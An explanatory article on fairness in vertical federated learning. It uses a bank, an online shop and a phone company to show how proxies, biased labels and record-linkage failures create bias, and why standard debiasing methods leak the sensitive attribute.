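# Fair machine learning in vertical federated learning: why decentralised features obstruct the standard methods, and what has been proposed instead

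## What is vertical federated learning, and when is a model trained this way unfair?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several devices or organisations hold, without moving the raw data to one place. Google proposed it in 2016 for mobile phones. Each phone helped train a model that predicts the next word its owner will type, while the owner's messages stayed on the phone. All the phones recorded the same kind of information about different people.

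Organisations are often in the reverse position. A bank and a retailer in the same city may have thousands of customers in common, but the bank has records of what they owe and the retailer has records of what they buy. In vertical federated learning (VFL), parties that hold different features of the same people train a model together. A feature is any recorded fact that goes into the model. The parties exchange intermediate results instead of raw data. *Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), reports that Webank, a Chinese bank, uses VFL with an invoice agency to build risk models for business customers. There is still less research on VFL than on the kind of system Google built. *A Bayesian Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Multivariate Reduced-Rank High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) attributes this largely to the difficulty of fitting a single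 model when no site has all the features of any one person.

### A bank, an online shop and a phone company

Suppose a bank wants a better model for deciding who gets a loan. It holds account data and knows which past borrowers repaid. Repayment is the label y, the outcome the model learns to predict, with y = 1 for a customer who repaid and y = 0 for one who defaulted. An online shop holds the same customers' purchase records. A phone company holds their usage data and their sex. Sex is the sensitive attribute s, a characteristic that should not improperly influence the decision, and the phone company does not feed it into the model.

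The bank is the active party, because it has the labels and starts the training task. The shop and the phone company are passive parties, which contribute features but have no labels. A server combines what the parties send. In this example the bank is also the server, as active parties usually are.

Published methods differ on who holds s, and this changes how hard the problem is. The constrained method in *Achieving Model Fairness in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2021) uses a trio very similar to the running example (a bank, an e-commerce company and a social network), but the active party and the server know both the sensitive attribute and the label. In *FairVFL* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), the sensitive attribute stays on separate platforms, away from both the server and the owner of the labels. In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif,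 Reddy and colleagues, 2026), one trusted party holds it and never shows it to the server. The running example is closer to these last two, because the phone company records sex and the bank records repayment.

### One training round

Training cannot start until the three companies know which customers they share. They usually find out through private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that identifies the customers on every list and hides the rest. The shop still learns which of its shoppers have both an account at the bank and a contract with the phone company. Liu and colleagues' survey mentions a method that hides this too, by training on the union of all the lists and generating synthetic data for people missing from a list, but it works only for one type of prediction task and requires more computation.

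After the matching, the parties repeat the following round until the model stops improving. The steps follow the general procedure in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

1. The parties take a batch of shared customers. Each runs its own local model on its own features, and the output is a vector of numbers, the local representation. For the shop, H₂ = G₂(x₂, θ₂), where x₂ stands for the purchases and θ₂ for the weights of the shop's model. Only the shop sees x₂ and θ₂.
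2. The shop and the phone company send their representations to the bank. The bank sees H₂ and H₃ for every customer in the batch, but no purchases or call records.
3. The bank joins these with its own H₁ into a unified representation, predicts repayment from it, and compares the prediction with the label. The size of the error is the loss, ℓ. The passive parties see neither the prediction nor the label.
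4. The bank works out how the loss would change if each number in each representation changed slightly. These rates of change are gradients. It updates its own part of the model and sends each party the gradient for that party's representation, ∂ℓ/∂H₂ to the shop and ∂ℓ/∂H₃ to the phone company.
5. Each party carries the gradient back into its own weights by the chain rule, ∂ℓ/∂θ₂ = Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂Hᵢ₂)(∂Hᵢ₂/∂θ₂), summing over the customers i in the batch, and adjusts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

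In a made-up example, each local model outputs one number and the bank adds them. For one customer, the bank's model gives 0.9, the shop's −0.4 and the phone company's 0.3, for a total of 0.8. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁸), converts this to a repayment probability of 0.69. The customer repaid, so the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, and the gradient is 0.69 − 1 = −0.31. The shop receives −0.31 and adjusts its weights to raise its output for this customer.

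The shop can also infer from the gradient that the customer repaid. A predicted probability lies between 0 and 1, so in this simple design the gradient is negative for every customer who repaid and positive for every one who defaulted. Liu and colleagues' survey reports that such label inference can be up to 100% accurate where the server's combining step has no trainable weights of its own. The survey also cites a proof that the server cannot recover a party's features exactly from plain representations without prior knowledge of the data. This assurance is narrow, because a bank usually knows a good deal about its customers.

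Encryption limits what each party sees. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) describes one design in which an outside coordinator creates a pair of keys and gives the parties the one that encrypts. The passive party encrypts its output, and the active party computes the loss on the encrypted numbers. Each party then adds a random number to its encrypted gradient before the coordinator decrypts it, so the coordinator sees only a masked value, and the party subtracts the random number afterwards. These steps require extra computing time and messages. The strictest protocols in Liu and colleagues' survey disclose only the final predictions, but the computation they need limits how far they scale.

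After training, each company keeps only its own part of the model, so a prediction for a new loan application needs a new representation from each of the three. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024; published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025) describes the same process in general terms. The active party receives embeddings during both training and prediction, but sends gradients back only during training.

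Horizontal federated learning, which Google uses on its phones, splits the same data table by rows instead of columns. The comparison below draws on Liu and colleagues' survey.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows (people) | Different at each party | The same at every party |
| Columns (features) | The same at every party | Different at each party |
| Typical case | Two banks in different regions | A bank, a shop and a phone company with shared customers |
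| What the parties exchange | Model weights or their gradients | Local representations and their gradients |
| What each party has at the end | A copy of the whole model | Its own part of the model |
| Who can score a new person | Any party alone | All the parties together |

For fairness, the most important difference is that a horizontal system keeps each customer's row whole. If a bank in such a system records its customers' sex, it also has each customer's repayment and prediction, so it can check its own data for unequal treatment, which no company in the vertical example can do.

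### What differential privacy adds

Cryptography hides the inputs to a calculation, but the result may still reveal something about a person. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, set by added noise, on how much a released result can reveal about one person. A procedure M that adds random noise and publishes the result is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record and every set R of possible results, Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ. With a small ε and a tiny δ, an observer can hardly tell from the result whether that person's record was included. Wasif and colleagues apply this to a table that counts how often each value of s occurs with each value of some feature. They scale down the table's values if its overall size exceeds a fixed bound, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times that bound, which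 by the standard analysis gives ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / σ. With σ = 5 and δ = 0.00001, ε is about 0.97, so apart from δ no result is more than about 2.6 times as likely with the person's record as without it. Wasif and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only this table and not the representations, gradients or model weights, a limit that is easy to overlook when a product is labelled "differentially private". NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database, and in 2025 it issued guidelines for judging such claims. Differential privacy also does not make a model fair, because a model that refuses women more often than men can still satisfy it.

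### Fair to whom, and by which measure?

In federated learning, "fairness" often means fairness to the participating organisations. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 121 papers and finds several meanings, including similar accuracy for every participant, rewards in proportion to contribution, and an equal chance to take part. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) even includes a notion based on how long participants wait for their incentive payments. By the reward-based measures, the credit model is fair if the bank pays the shop and the phone company properly for their data, however the model treats the women who apply for loans. From here on, "fairness" means fairness to the people the model scores.

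The model can treat women and men differently even though it never receives their sex, because purchases and phone use partly give it away. Whether the difference is unfair depends on the definition. Write ŷ = 1 for an approved loan, and imagine that the model scores 100 women and 100 men with these results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who repay | 60 | 80 |
| Approved, among those who repay | 48 | 64 |
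| Customers who default | 40 | 20 |
| Approved, among those who default | 4 | 4 |

**Demographic parity** holds when each group receives the favourable prediction at the same rate:

Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = woman) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = man).

The bank approves 52% of the women and 68% of the men, so the model fails.

**Equal opportunity** compares only the people who repay, and so equalises true positive rates:

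Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = woman) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = man).

Of those who repay, the bank approves 48 of 60 women and 64 of 80 men. Both are 80%, and the model passes.

**Equalized odds** adds the same condition for people who default, the false positive rate:

Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = v, s = woman) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = v, s = man), for v = 0 and v = 1.

The bank approves 10% of the women who default and 20% of the men who do, so the model fails.

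Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the second and third definitions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they found the first, demographic parity, inadequate. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by selecting creditworthy men but choosing women carelessly, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever the groups repay at different rates. In this example, a model that approved exactly the people who repay would approve 60% of women and 80% of men, which satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity.

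The conflict remains when the model is imperfect. Let r be a group's repayment rate, t its true positive rate and f its false positive rate. The group's approval rate is rt + (1 − r)f. Under equalized odds, t and f are the same for both sexes, so the two approval rates differ by (0.8 − 0.6)(t − f). This difference is zero only if t = f, in which case the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often and is useless to the bank. Someone therefore has to choose between the definitions before training starts.

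Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because checking them requires only the joint distribution of prediction, label and sensitive attribute, which consists of eight proportions for a yes-or-no decision and two groups. An organisation with all three columns can easily calculate these, but in the example the bank has ŷ and y, and the phone company has s.

The case for equalized odds rests on trusting the label. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give a reason not to: a prejudiced employer turns a qualified applicant down, the applicant has no income, and the applicant defaults. The default is real, and a perfect model would predict it, but it happened partly because of who the applicant was. Their alternative, **counterfactual fairness**, holds when a person's prediction would be the same had their sensitive attribute been different:

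Pr(ŷ(s←a) = v | x, s = a) = Pr(ŷ(s←b) = v | x, s = a), for every prediction v and every alternative value b.

Here x is the person's observed features, and ŷ(s←b) is the prediction if s had been b. The bank's model fails this criterion if it predicts refusal for a woman but would have predicted approval had she been a man.

Changing the entry for sex and running the model again does not test this, because the credit model never reads that entry. Its output would stay the same for every customer, so any such model would pass. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that gender influences job opportunities, so the same person with a different gender would probably have different financial data. Kusner and colleagues describe a calculation with three steps. The analyst infers from the person's record the background factors that sex did not cause, sets s to the other value,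 and recomputes everything that depends on s, including the prediction. In the example, the analyst would have to work out what the woman's salary, purchases and phone use would have been had she been a man. This requires a causal model of columns that three companies hold separately, and Kusner and colleagues themselves call specifying such a model a strong assumption.

Counterfactual fairness protects individuals. A bank can approve men and women at equal rates and still make decisions that would change if the applicant's sex were different, which is why Wasif and colleagues don't use the group measures. Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that sex does not influence, directly or indirectly. Few of a bank's best predictors are likely to qualify. Salary probably does not, and the definition does not settle whether a lender may use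 it anyway as a legitimate sign of ability to repay. That is a question of policy.

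## How does bias enter the joint model when the sensitive attribute is not an input?

The credit model can treat women worse than men even though no company feeds their sex into it. The bank's labels may record past unequal treatment, the features may stand in for sex, or matching customers before training may lose more people from one group than from another.

### Labels that record past treatment

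The bank trains the model to predict repayment, so the model learns to reproduce any unfairness in the bank's lending history. Suppose 80% of women and 80% of men would repay a loan on equal terms, but the bank used to charge women higher interest, and one in ten of the women who would otherwise have repaid defaulted because of it. The bank's records then show repayment rates of 72% for women and 80% for men. A model that predicts these records perfectly rates women as worse risks and still passes equalized odds. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in health records, where models trained on the results of past discrimination learn the pattern and penalise the groups that suffered it.

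The bank also has labels only for people to whom it lent money. If its loan officers once refused women unless their finances were exceptional, the training data contain few women with ordinary finances, so the model has little data for assessing such applicants.

If all the data were in one place, an analyst could find the gap between 72% and 80% with a single query, but the bank and the phone company each hold only half of the data required.

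Biased labels can cause the model to approve women and men at different rates only if the three companies' combined features contain information about sex. Without that information, the model could not distinguish women from men, so it would approve both at the same rate.

### Proxies split between companies

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, from which someone could partly infer the sensitive attribute. Wasif and colleagues point out that in VFL, proxies can be spread across several institutions. This makes them harder to find, because weak proxies become stronger when a model combines them.

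Suppose the bank, the shop and the phone company each contribute one yes/no feature, and each feature guesses a customer's sex correctly 70% of the time. Suppose also that half the customers are women and that the features are independent given sex. In other words, among customers of the same sex, whether one feature guesses correctly has no bearing on whether the others do. A majority vote of the three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

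0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

So the majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. All three features agree for 37% of customers (34.3% where all are right and 2.7% where all are wrong), and for these customers the vote is right 0.343/0.370 = 92.7% of the time. With five such companies, the vote would be right 83.7% of the time. Real features usually overlap, so each additional one helps less than this, and an exact copy of an existing feature would add nothing.

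This matters even if the model never predicts sex. Suppose that, after training on the bank's lending history, the model approves anyone who has the value typical of men on at least two of the three features. It then approves 78.4% of men and 21.6% of women, a gap of 56.8 percentage points. A model that used only the shop's feature would approve 70% of men and 30% of women, so the shop could examine its own column, find a gap of 40 points, and still underestimate the gap in the joint model.

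In the extreme case, the shop would find nothing. Let s be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The shop's feature A is a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1 for each customer. The bank's feature is B = A XOR s, so B equals A for men and 1 − A for women.

| Customers | A (shop) | B (bank) | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the men | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other half of the men | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half of the women | 0 | 1 | 1 |
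| The other half of the women | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Features A and B are each 1 for half of the men and half of the women. Each feature is independent of sex, so even an auditor who knew every customer's sex would find no association in either column alone. But together the two columns determine sex exactly, because their values match for every man and differ for every woman.

Even a simple model that only adds up one number from each party can treat the sexes very differently, although it cannot separate them completely in this example. If it adds A and B and approves customers with a total of 2, it approves half of the men and none of the women.

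An exact XOR pattern is unlikely in real purchase records, but the example shows that companies cannot rule out bias in the joint model by auditing only their own columns, even if none of them finds any.

### Bias in models trained without any correction

Qi and colleagues tested how much information about sex a joint model retains when sex is not an input. They trained models on Adult, a public dataset for predicting income, and divided its feature fields at random among three simulated platforms. They then used five classifiers, which they call attackers, to predict each person's sex from the unified representation. The attackers reached an F1 score of about 79, where random guessing would score roughly 50. F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true cases found. With the correction that Qi and colleagues propose, the score fell to about 50.

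The score was also about 79 when the same models trained on centralised data, so splitting the columns neither created the problem nor protected against it. On a dataset of news reading, with clicks, searches and browsing on separate platforms, the attackers scored about 70 for sex under both kinds of training. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they scored about 87. Age was harder to recover, with scores of about 48 on Adult and about 20 on the news data, not far above the 16 or so that remained after correction.

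These results are weaker evidence about scattered proxies than they may seem. One of the Adult inputs is family relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife", so whichever platform received that column had a very strong proxy on its own. Likewise, in CelebA, one platform held the photographs. The news data come closest to the running example, but the reported attacks are on the unified representation rather than on each platform's own, so they do not show how much combining the representations added. The attacks also measure what a representation contains, some of which a model may ignore when it makes its prediction.

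Liu and colleagues trained models with FedBCD, a standard VFL method with no fairness correction, and compared error rates between two groups in each of three datasets. The columns were split among six parties. The table gives the absolute differences between the groups, first for a linear model and then for a neural network.

| Dataset and prediction | Groups compared | False positive gap (linear / neural) | False negative gap (linear / neural) |
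|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Women and men | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| Compas: reoffending | African-American and Caucasian people | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| Crime: violent crime rate | Communities with a higher and a lower share of Black residents | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.31 |

On Adult, the linear model was right about 85% of the time. Despite this high overall accuracy, among people who earned more than $50,000, the share it wrongly placed below that level differed by 18 percentage points between women and men. However, Liu and colleagues list gender among the Adult features, so their figures do not show how large the gap would be without it. Qi and colleagues left sex out but did not report gaps in decisions. The two experiments make it plausible that a vertical model discriminates through proxies alone, but neither measures this directly.

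### Customers lost in the matching

Both groups of researchers started with records that were already joined, so every person was present on every platform. Real companies have to match their customer lists first. *Entity Augmentation for Efficient Classification of Vertically Partitioned Data with Limited Overlap* (Amalanshu, 2024) defines the training set as the intersection of all the parties' lists, so a customer is left out if they have no contract with the phone company, or if they have one but the matching fails to find it.

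How often record matching fails depends on what the companies can compare. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) distinguishes private set intersection, which relies on a shared unique identifier, from privacy-preserving record linkage, which companies use when they have no such identifier and must compare details such as addresses. Wu, Vatsalan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Cost Constrained Privacy-Aware Record Linkage*, describe a common form of record linkage. Each company encodes names and addresses as strings of bits, so that similar spellings give similar strings. It then sorts the encoded records into bins and sends them to an outside linkage unit. The unit compares records in corresponding bins, and a classifier decides which pairs belong to the same person.

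People who change their names or addresses are harder to match. Wu and colleagues expect this to affect women more, because of marriage and separation, and in their test on synthetic Australian data, matching was considerably less accurate for women. Women's records in those data were fewer and contained more errors, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. They also warn that the dummy records some systems add for differential privacy could make the disparity worse. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* used real people's records and found that men were more likely than women to be matched correctly. Of the people the system failed to link correctly, 64.7% had completely different surnames in the two sources.

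For ethnicity and income, some of the largest studies come from the US Census Bureau, which gives survey records an anonymous key so that it can link them to other government data. Bond, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *The Nature of the Bias When Studying Only Linkable Person Records*, calculated the share of records that received a key:

| Group | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 74.4% | 87.1% |
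| Non-Hispanic | 90.6% | 93.6% |
| In poverty | 79.1% | 88.5% |
| Not in poverty | 89.5% | 93.3% |
| Women | 88.4% | 92.9% |
| Men | 87.7% | 92.2% |

Bond and colleagues mention likely reasons, including multiple surnames, recent moves, and people missing from the government's reference files. The gaps narrowed in 2010, when the Bureau tested extra search steps and added records of taxpayers without Social Security numbers. Women did slightly better than men in both years, so the surname problem does not always decide the result.

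The disadvantages can accumulate. Limburg, Motro and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Health Disparities by Integrating Electronic Health Records with Census Data*, estimated the chance that a hospital patient's record would receive the same kind of key. It was 99.6% for a White, non-Hispanic, English-speaking man with private insurance and 35.3% for an uninsured Hispanic man of "other" race who spoke only Spanish. These cases were chosen for contrast, and 94% of the sampled patients overall received a key.

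Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) used data from children's intensive care to test the rule that links hospital records in England (*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*). The rule missed 4.1% of true matches. The odds of a missed match were 3.59 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 1.35 times as high for Asian patients. Patients from the most deprived areas had slightly lower odds than those from the least deprived. *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage* reports that, among mental health patients in south London, those in every other recorded ethnic group were less likely to match than White patients.

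The pattern for income is less consistent. Randall, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error*, checked four large Australian health datasets against high-quality reference links. Matching was worse for poorer people in Western Australian hospital records, but worse for richer people in New South Wales hospital records. It was worse for younger people in all four datasets and for people in remote areas in three. Randall and colleagues also criticise studies that only compare matched and unmatched people, as Bond and colleagues do, because an unmatched person may not be in the other dataset at all. This objection is serious for research on matching errors, but it matters less for the bank, whose model trains without these customers either way.

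A bank with two partners has to match each customer twice. If the 2010 Census Bureau rates applied to each match, and failures were independent, about 76% of Hispanic customers and 88% of the others would remain. A customer list that was 20% Hispanic would become a training set that was about 18% Hispanic. This change is modest, and it would be smaller if the same people failed to match both times. Which people are lost from the data may matter more, since those who have moved recently or have little money may repay differently from the rest of their group. Unmatched customers also cannot get a prediction from the joint model later.

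The matching can also join records from two different people. In 2021 the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, warned that matching by name alone was more likely to confuse Hispanic, Black and Asian people, whose communities have less variety in surnames. In the credit example, such an error would attach a stranger's purchases to a customer's repayment record. *Entity Resolution and Federated Learning get a Federated Resolution* (2018) reports that models improved significantly when the matching avoided joining records with different labels, such as those of a borrower who repaid and one who defaulted. It does not compare the effect across social groups, and none of the matching studies trained a vertical model to see whether its decisions became less fair.

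Statisticians can partly correct for missing people by giving more weight to the matched people who resemble them. *Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data* (2026) found that average earnings came out too high when researchers kept only the wage earners they could link, and that reweighting reduced the error. The phone company could calculate such weights by sex, because it knows which of its customers matched. If 80% of its female customers and 90% of its male customers matched, each matched woman would count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times in training and each matched man 1/0.9 = 1.11 times. But the bank calculates the loss, so it would need every customer's weight, which would reveal the customer's sex.

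## Which step of each standard fairness method needs the data in one place?

Standard methods for making a model fairer assume that one organisation has the whole data table, but none of the four below needs the bank's, the shop's and the phone company's features side by side. Each one joins the sensitive attribute to a few other facts about the same customer, such as the label or the score. Qi and colleagues therefore claim too much when they cite that assumption to call most standard methods "usually inapplicable in federated scenarios", as do Liu and colleagues when they argue that privacy rules out the pooled dataset these methods require.

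Reweighing changes the data before training. Constrained training and adversarial debiasing change the training itself, and group-specific thresholds change the decisions afterwards. The examples use 100 shared customers, 50 men and 50 women. Thirty of the men and 20 of the women repaid their loans.

### Reweighing

Reweighing gives each customer a weight in the training loss, so that sex and repayment no longer go together in the weighted data. The weight is the share of customers one would expect with a given sex and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share actually observed:

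w(s, y) = P(s)P(y) / P(s, y).

Half of the customers are men and half of all customers repaid, so the expected share of every combination is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| | Customers | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid | 30 | 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83 | 25 |
| Men who defaulted | 20 | 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25 | 25 |
| Women who repaid | 20 | 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25 | 25 |
| Women who defaulted | 30 | 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83 | 25 |

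In the weighted data, half of the men and half of the women repay, so the model gains less from using purchases or phone use as a stand-in for sex.

Calculating the weights requires only the four counts in the table. The bank already knows that 50 customers repaid, and the phone company knows that 50 are women, so they are missing only the number of women who repaid, which is 20. The two companies could find that number through secure computation without showing each other their lists, then get the other three counts by subtraction.

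Applying the weights reveals each customer's sex to the bank. The bank calculates each customer's loss, so it needs each customer's weight, and it already knows who repaid. A good payer with a weight of 0.83 must be a man, and one with a weight of 1.25 must be a woman. The same leak occurs whenever reweighing has any effect. The formula can also be written as w(s, y) = P(y) / P(y | s), so men and women with the same label get the same weight only if both sexes repay at the same rate, in which case every weight is 1 and reweighing does nothing.

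A related method, sampling, drops some customers from the over-represented combinations and duplicates some from the under-represented ones. It reveals less, but the bank can still infer that a good payer who appears twice in its training list is a woman.

Reweighing also doesn't always make the model fairer. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) tested it on data split by rows, with weights calculated from all parties' counts. On Adult, the income dataset, the gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from about 17 or 18 percentage points to between 1 and 3. On Compas, the reoffending dataset, the gap between white and non-white defendants started at 6.5 to 7.8 points and fell by less than one point.

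### Constrained training

Constrained training sets a limit on the gap between the groups and looks for the most accurate model within that limit. One version, which Liu and colleagues take from earlier work on centralised data, compares the losses of customers who repaid:

minimise L(θ) subject to |ℓ_w(θ) − ℓ_m(θ)| ≤ ε.

L is the average loss over all customers, ℓ_w is the average loss over women who repaid, ℓ_m is the same for men who repaid, and ε is the largest gap the bank will tolerate. The constraint uses losses instead of approval rates because approval rates change in jumps, which leaves training with no gradient to follow. A model can therefore satisfy the constraint and still approve women and men who repaid at somewhat different rates.

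During training, the gap has a price, μ, which rises as long as the gap is too large. Suppose the loss is higher for women. The price then changes how much each customer's gradient counts:

- for a woman who repaid, 1/n + μ/n_w
- for a man who repaid, 1/n − μ/n_m
- for anyone who defaulted, 1/n

Here n is the number of customers, and n_w and n_m are the numbers of women and men who repaid. With n = 100, n_w = 20, n_m = 30 and μ = 0.1, the three multipliers are 0.015, 0.0067 and 0.01. A woman who repaid counts 1.5 times as much as without the constraint, and a man who repaid counts 0.67 times as much. In effect, this is reweighing with weights that can change in every round.

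The method needs the sensitive attribute at two points in each round. The first is the calculation of ℓ_w and ℓ_m, the average losses for women and men, which the server uses to adjust the fairness penalty. The bank has the predictions and labels needed to compute each loss, but the phone company knows which customers are women. Because the server needs only the two averages, secure computation could again supply them.

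The second point comes when the bank sends gradients to the companies that hold the features, because each customer's gradient must already include the right multiplier. On centralised data, one program applies the multipliers and updates all the weights. In a vertical system, separating the features causes no problem at this step, because each company still updates its own weights as in ordinary training. But the bank lacks the multipliers, because they depend on sex, which it does not know. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the active party and the server know the sensitive attribute. If the phone company supplied the multipliers, the bank would learn the sex of every customer who repaid, but not of those who defaulted, who all have the same multiplier.

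### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains a second model, the adversary, to guess the sensitive attribute from what the main model produces. The main model learns to predict repayment while making the adversary's guesses as bad as possible. When the adversary reads the unified representation H, the objective on centralised data is

min over θ, max over φ: L_task(θ) − λ L_adv(θ, φ).

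θ stands for all the weights of the credit model, including the local models, and φ for the adversary's weights. L_task is the average error in predicting repayment, and L_adv is the adversary's average error in guessing sex from H. The adversary adjusts φ to reduce L_adv, which makes the whole expression larger. The credit model adjusts θ to make it smaller, either by predicting repayment better or by hiding sex more thoroughly. The number λ sets how much hiding sex matters compared with accuracy. If half the customers are women and H contains no information about sex, the adversary's best possible loss is ln 2, about 0.69, which it gets by answering "50%" for everyone.

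In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) place the adversary at the end of the model, where it receives the prediction. For demographic parity, it needs nothing else. For equalized odds, it also receives the label, so that it can detect only the information about the sensitive attribute that the label does not already explain. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people with the favourable label. They prove that a model satisfies demographic parity if even the best possible adversary can learn nothing about the sensitive attribute from its prediction, and they give a matching proof for equalized odds. On the Adult dataset, their method equalised the error rates of women and men to within about 1%. They warn that this kind of training is hard to get to converge.

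Their update rule for the credit model has three parts. The model takes its usual step towards better predictions, removes any part of that step that would help the adversary, and then takes a further step that hurts the adversary:

∇L_task − proj(∇L_task) − α∇L_adv.

The projection is the part of the first gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, and α sets the size of the extra step. All the gradients are with respect to the credit model's weights.

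One of their small examples shows what a model can lose when it never receives the sensitive attribute. The inputs are a group r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u, which is one unit higher on average in group 1. An ordinary model predicts from 0.7u + 0.7r. The adversarially trained model uses 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, which subtracts group 1's average advantage from the measurement. A linear model that received only u could not do this subtraction, and could satisfy the same adversary only by giving everyone the same score. The credit model cannot do the subtraction either, because it does not receive the sensitive attribute.

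Training the adversary requires each customer's sex together with the customer's representation, or at least the prediction for that customer. Qi and colleagues write that ordinary adversarial learning relies on storing the input data and the sensitive attribute together, but the adversary never uses the input data. They describe the obvious solution, in which the server sends the unified representation to the platform that has the sensitive attribute, and that platform trains the adversary and sends back its gradients. They reject this version because the representation contains private information about customers that the other platform should not have. Their own method alters the representation before sending it.

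The gradients returned to the bank are also a privacy risk. With a simple linear adversary, they point in opposite directions for women and men, so the bank could use them to sort its customers into two groups by sex.

Training the adversary may not require everyone's sensitive attribute. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work by Beutel and colleagues in which an adversary trained on very few examples could enforce a fairness condition. If that holds for credit data, the bank could ask a small group of volunteers for their sex and train the adversary on their data alone. If the volunteers differ from other customers, though, the adversary would fail to detect some of the proxies.

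### Group-specific thresholds

The last method keeps the trained model unchanged and adjusts the score a customer needs for approval. Suppose the bank approves everyone with a score above 0.6. Among customers who repay, 12 of the 20 women (60%) and 24 of the 30 men (80%) pass. If the bank lowers the threshold for women to 0.5 and four more of these women pass, both true positive rates are 80% and the model satisfies equal opportunity.

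Equalized odds is harder to reach with thresholds. Each threshold gives a group a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and both rates must match across the two groups. Hardt and colleagues note that this may be impossible with a single threshold for each group, apart from approving everyone or no one. They instead use two thresholds for a group and decide at random for people whose scores fall between them. The result can be no more accurate than the scores are for the group the model predicts worse, so the bank has a reason to collect better data about that group.

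Choosing the thresholds requires the joint distribution of the score, the label and the sensitive attribute, but none of the features. Equal opportunity requires only separate counts of the women and men who repaid and scored above each candidate threshold. Secure computation could provide these counts too.

Making decisions requires more, because the bank needs each new applicant's score and, if it is between 0.5 and 0.6, the applicant's sex. Above 0.6 the bank approves everyone, and below 0.5 it refuses everyone. The phone company could supply the applicant's sex through a protocol that tells the bank only "approve" or "refuse". But the bank knows the score, so if an applicant with 0.55 is approved, it can infer that she is a woman. Encrypting the calculation does not prevent this leak, because the decision itself reveals the sex. The leak would be smaller if the bank did not see the score,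 or if the rule involved some randomness.

Liu and colleagues tested a method that sets thresholds on the scores of the uncorrected models described earlier to aim for equalized odds. They gave it the pooled dataset that they say it requires.

| Linear model | Accuracy before / after | False positive gap before / after | False negative gap before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.1% / 73.2% | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.18 / 0.04 |
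| Compas | 69.3% / 66.7% | 0.14 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.05 |
| Crime | 88.7% / 85.2% | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.19 |

The large loss of accuracy on Adult makes thresholds look worse than they probably are. About three quarters of the people in that dataset earn less than $50,000, so a model that predicted the lower income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time. It would also satisfy equalized odds, because everyone would get the same prediction. A threshold method that aimed for the highest accuracy could choose this rule, so it should not score as low as 73%, apart from chance differences between the training and test data. The tested version was probably optimising something else.

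### Are the methods really inapplicable?

Whether a method works in a vertical system depends mainly on who has the sensitive attribute. In the table, the bank is both the active party and the server. An outsider is an organisation, such as a government agency, that contributes no features to the model.

| Method and what it joins for each person | The active party has s | A passive party has s | An outsider has s | Nobody has recorded s |
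|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reweighing:** s and label | Works | Secure computation gives the counts, but the weights reveal s to the bank | Same, once the outsider has matched its records to the bank's | Cannot start |
| **Constrained training:** s, label and prediction, with gradients going to every feature holder | Works | Secure computation gives the group losses, but the multipliers reveal s for customers who repaid | Same, and the outsider must take part in every round | Cannot start |
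| **Adversarial debiasing:** s and representation, plus the label for equalized odds | Works | The passive party sees the representation, or the bank sees s | The outsider sees the representation in every round, or the bank sees s | Cannot start |
| **Group-specific thresholds:** s, label and score, then s and score for each decision | Works if the bank also records s for new applicants | Secure computation gives the counts, but some decisions reveal s | Same, and the outsider must help with new applications | Cannot start |

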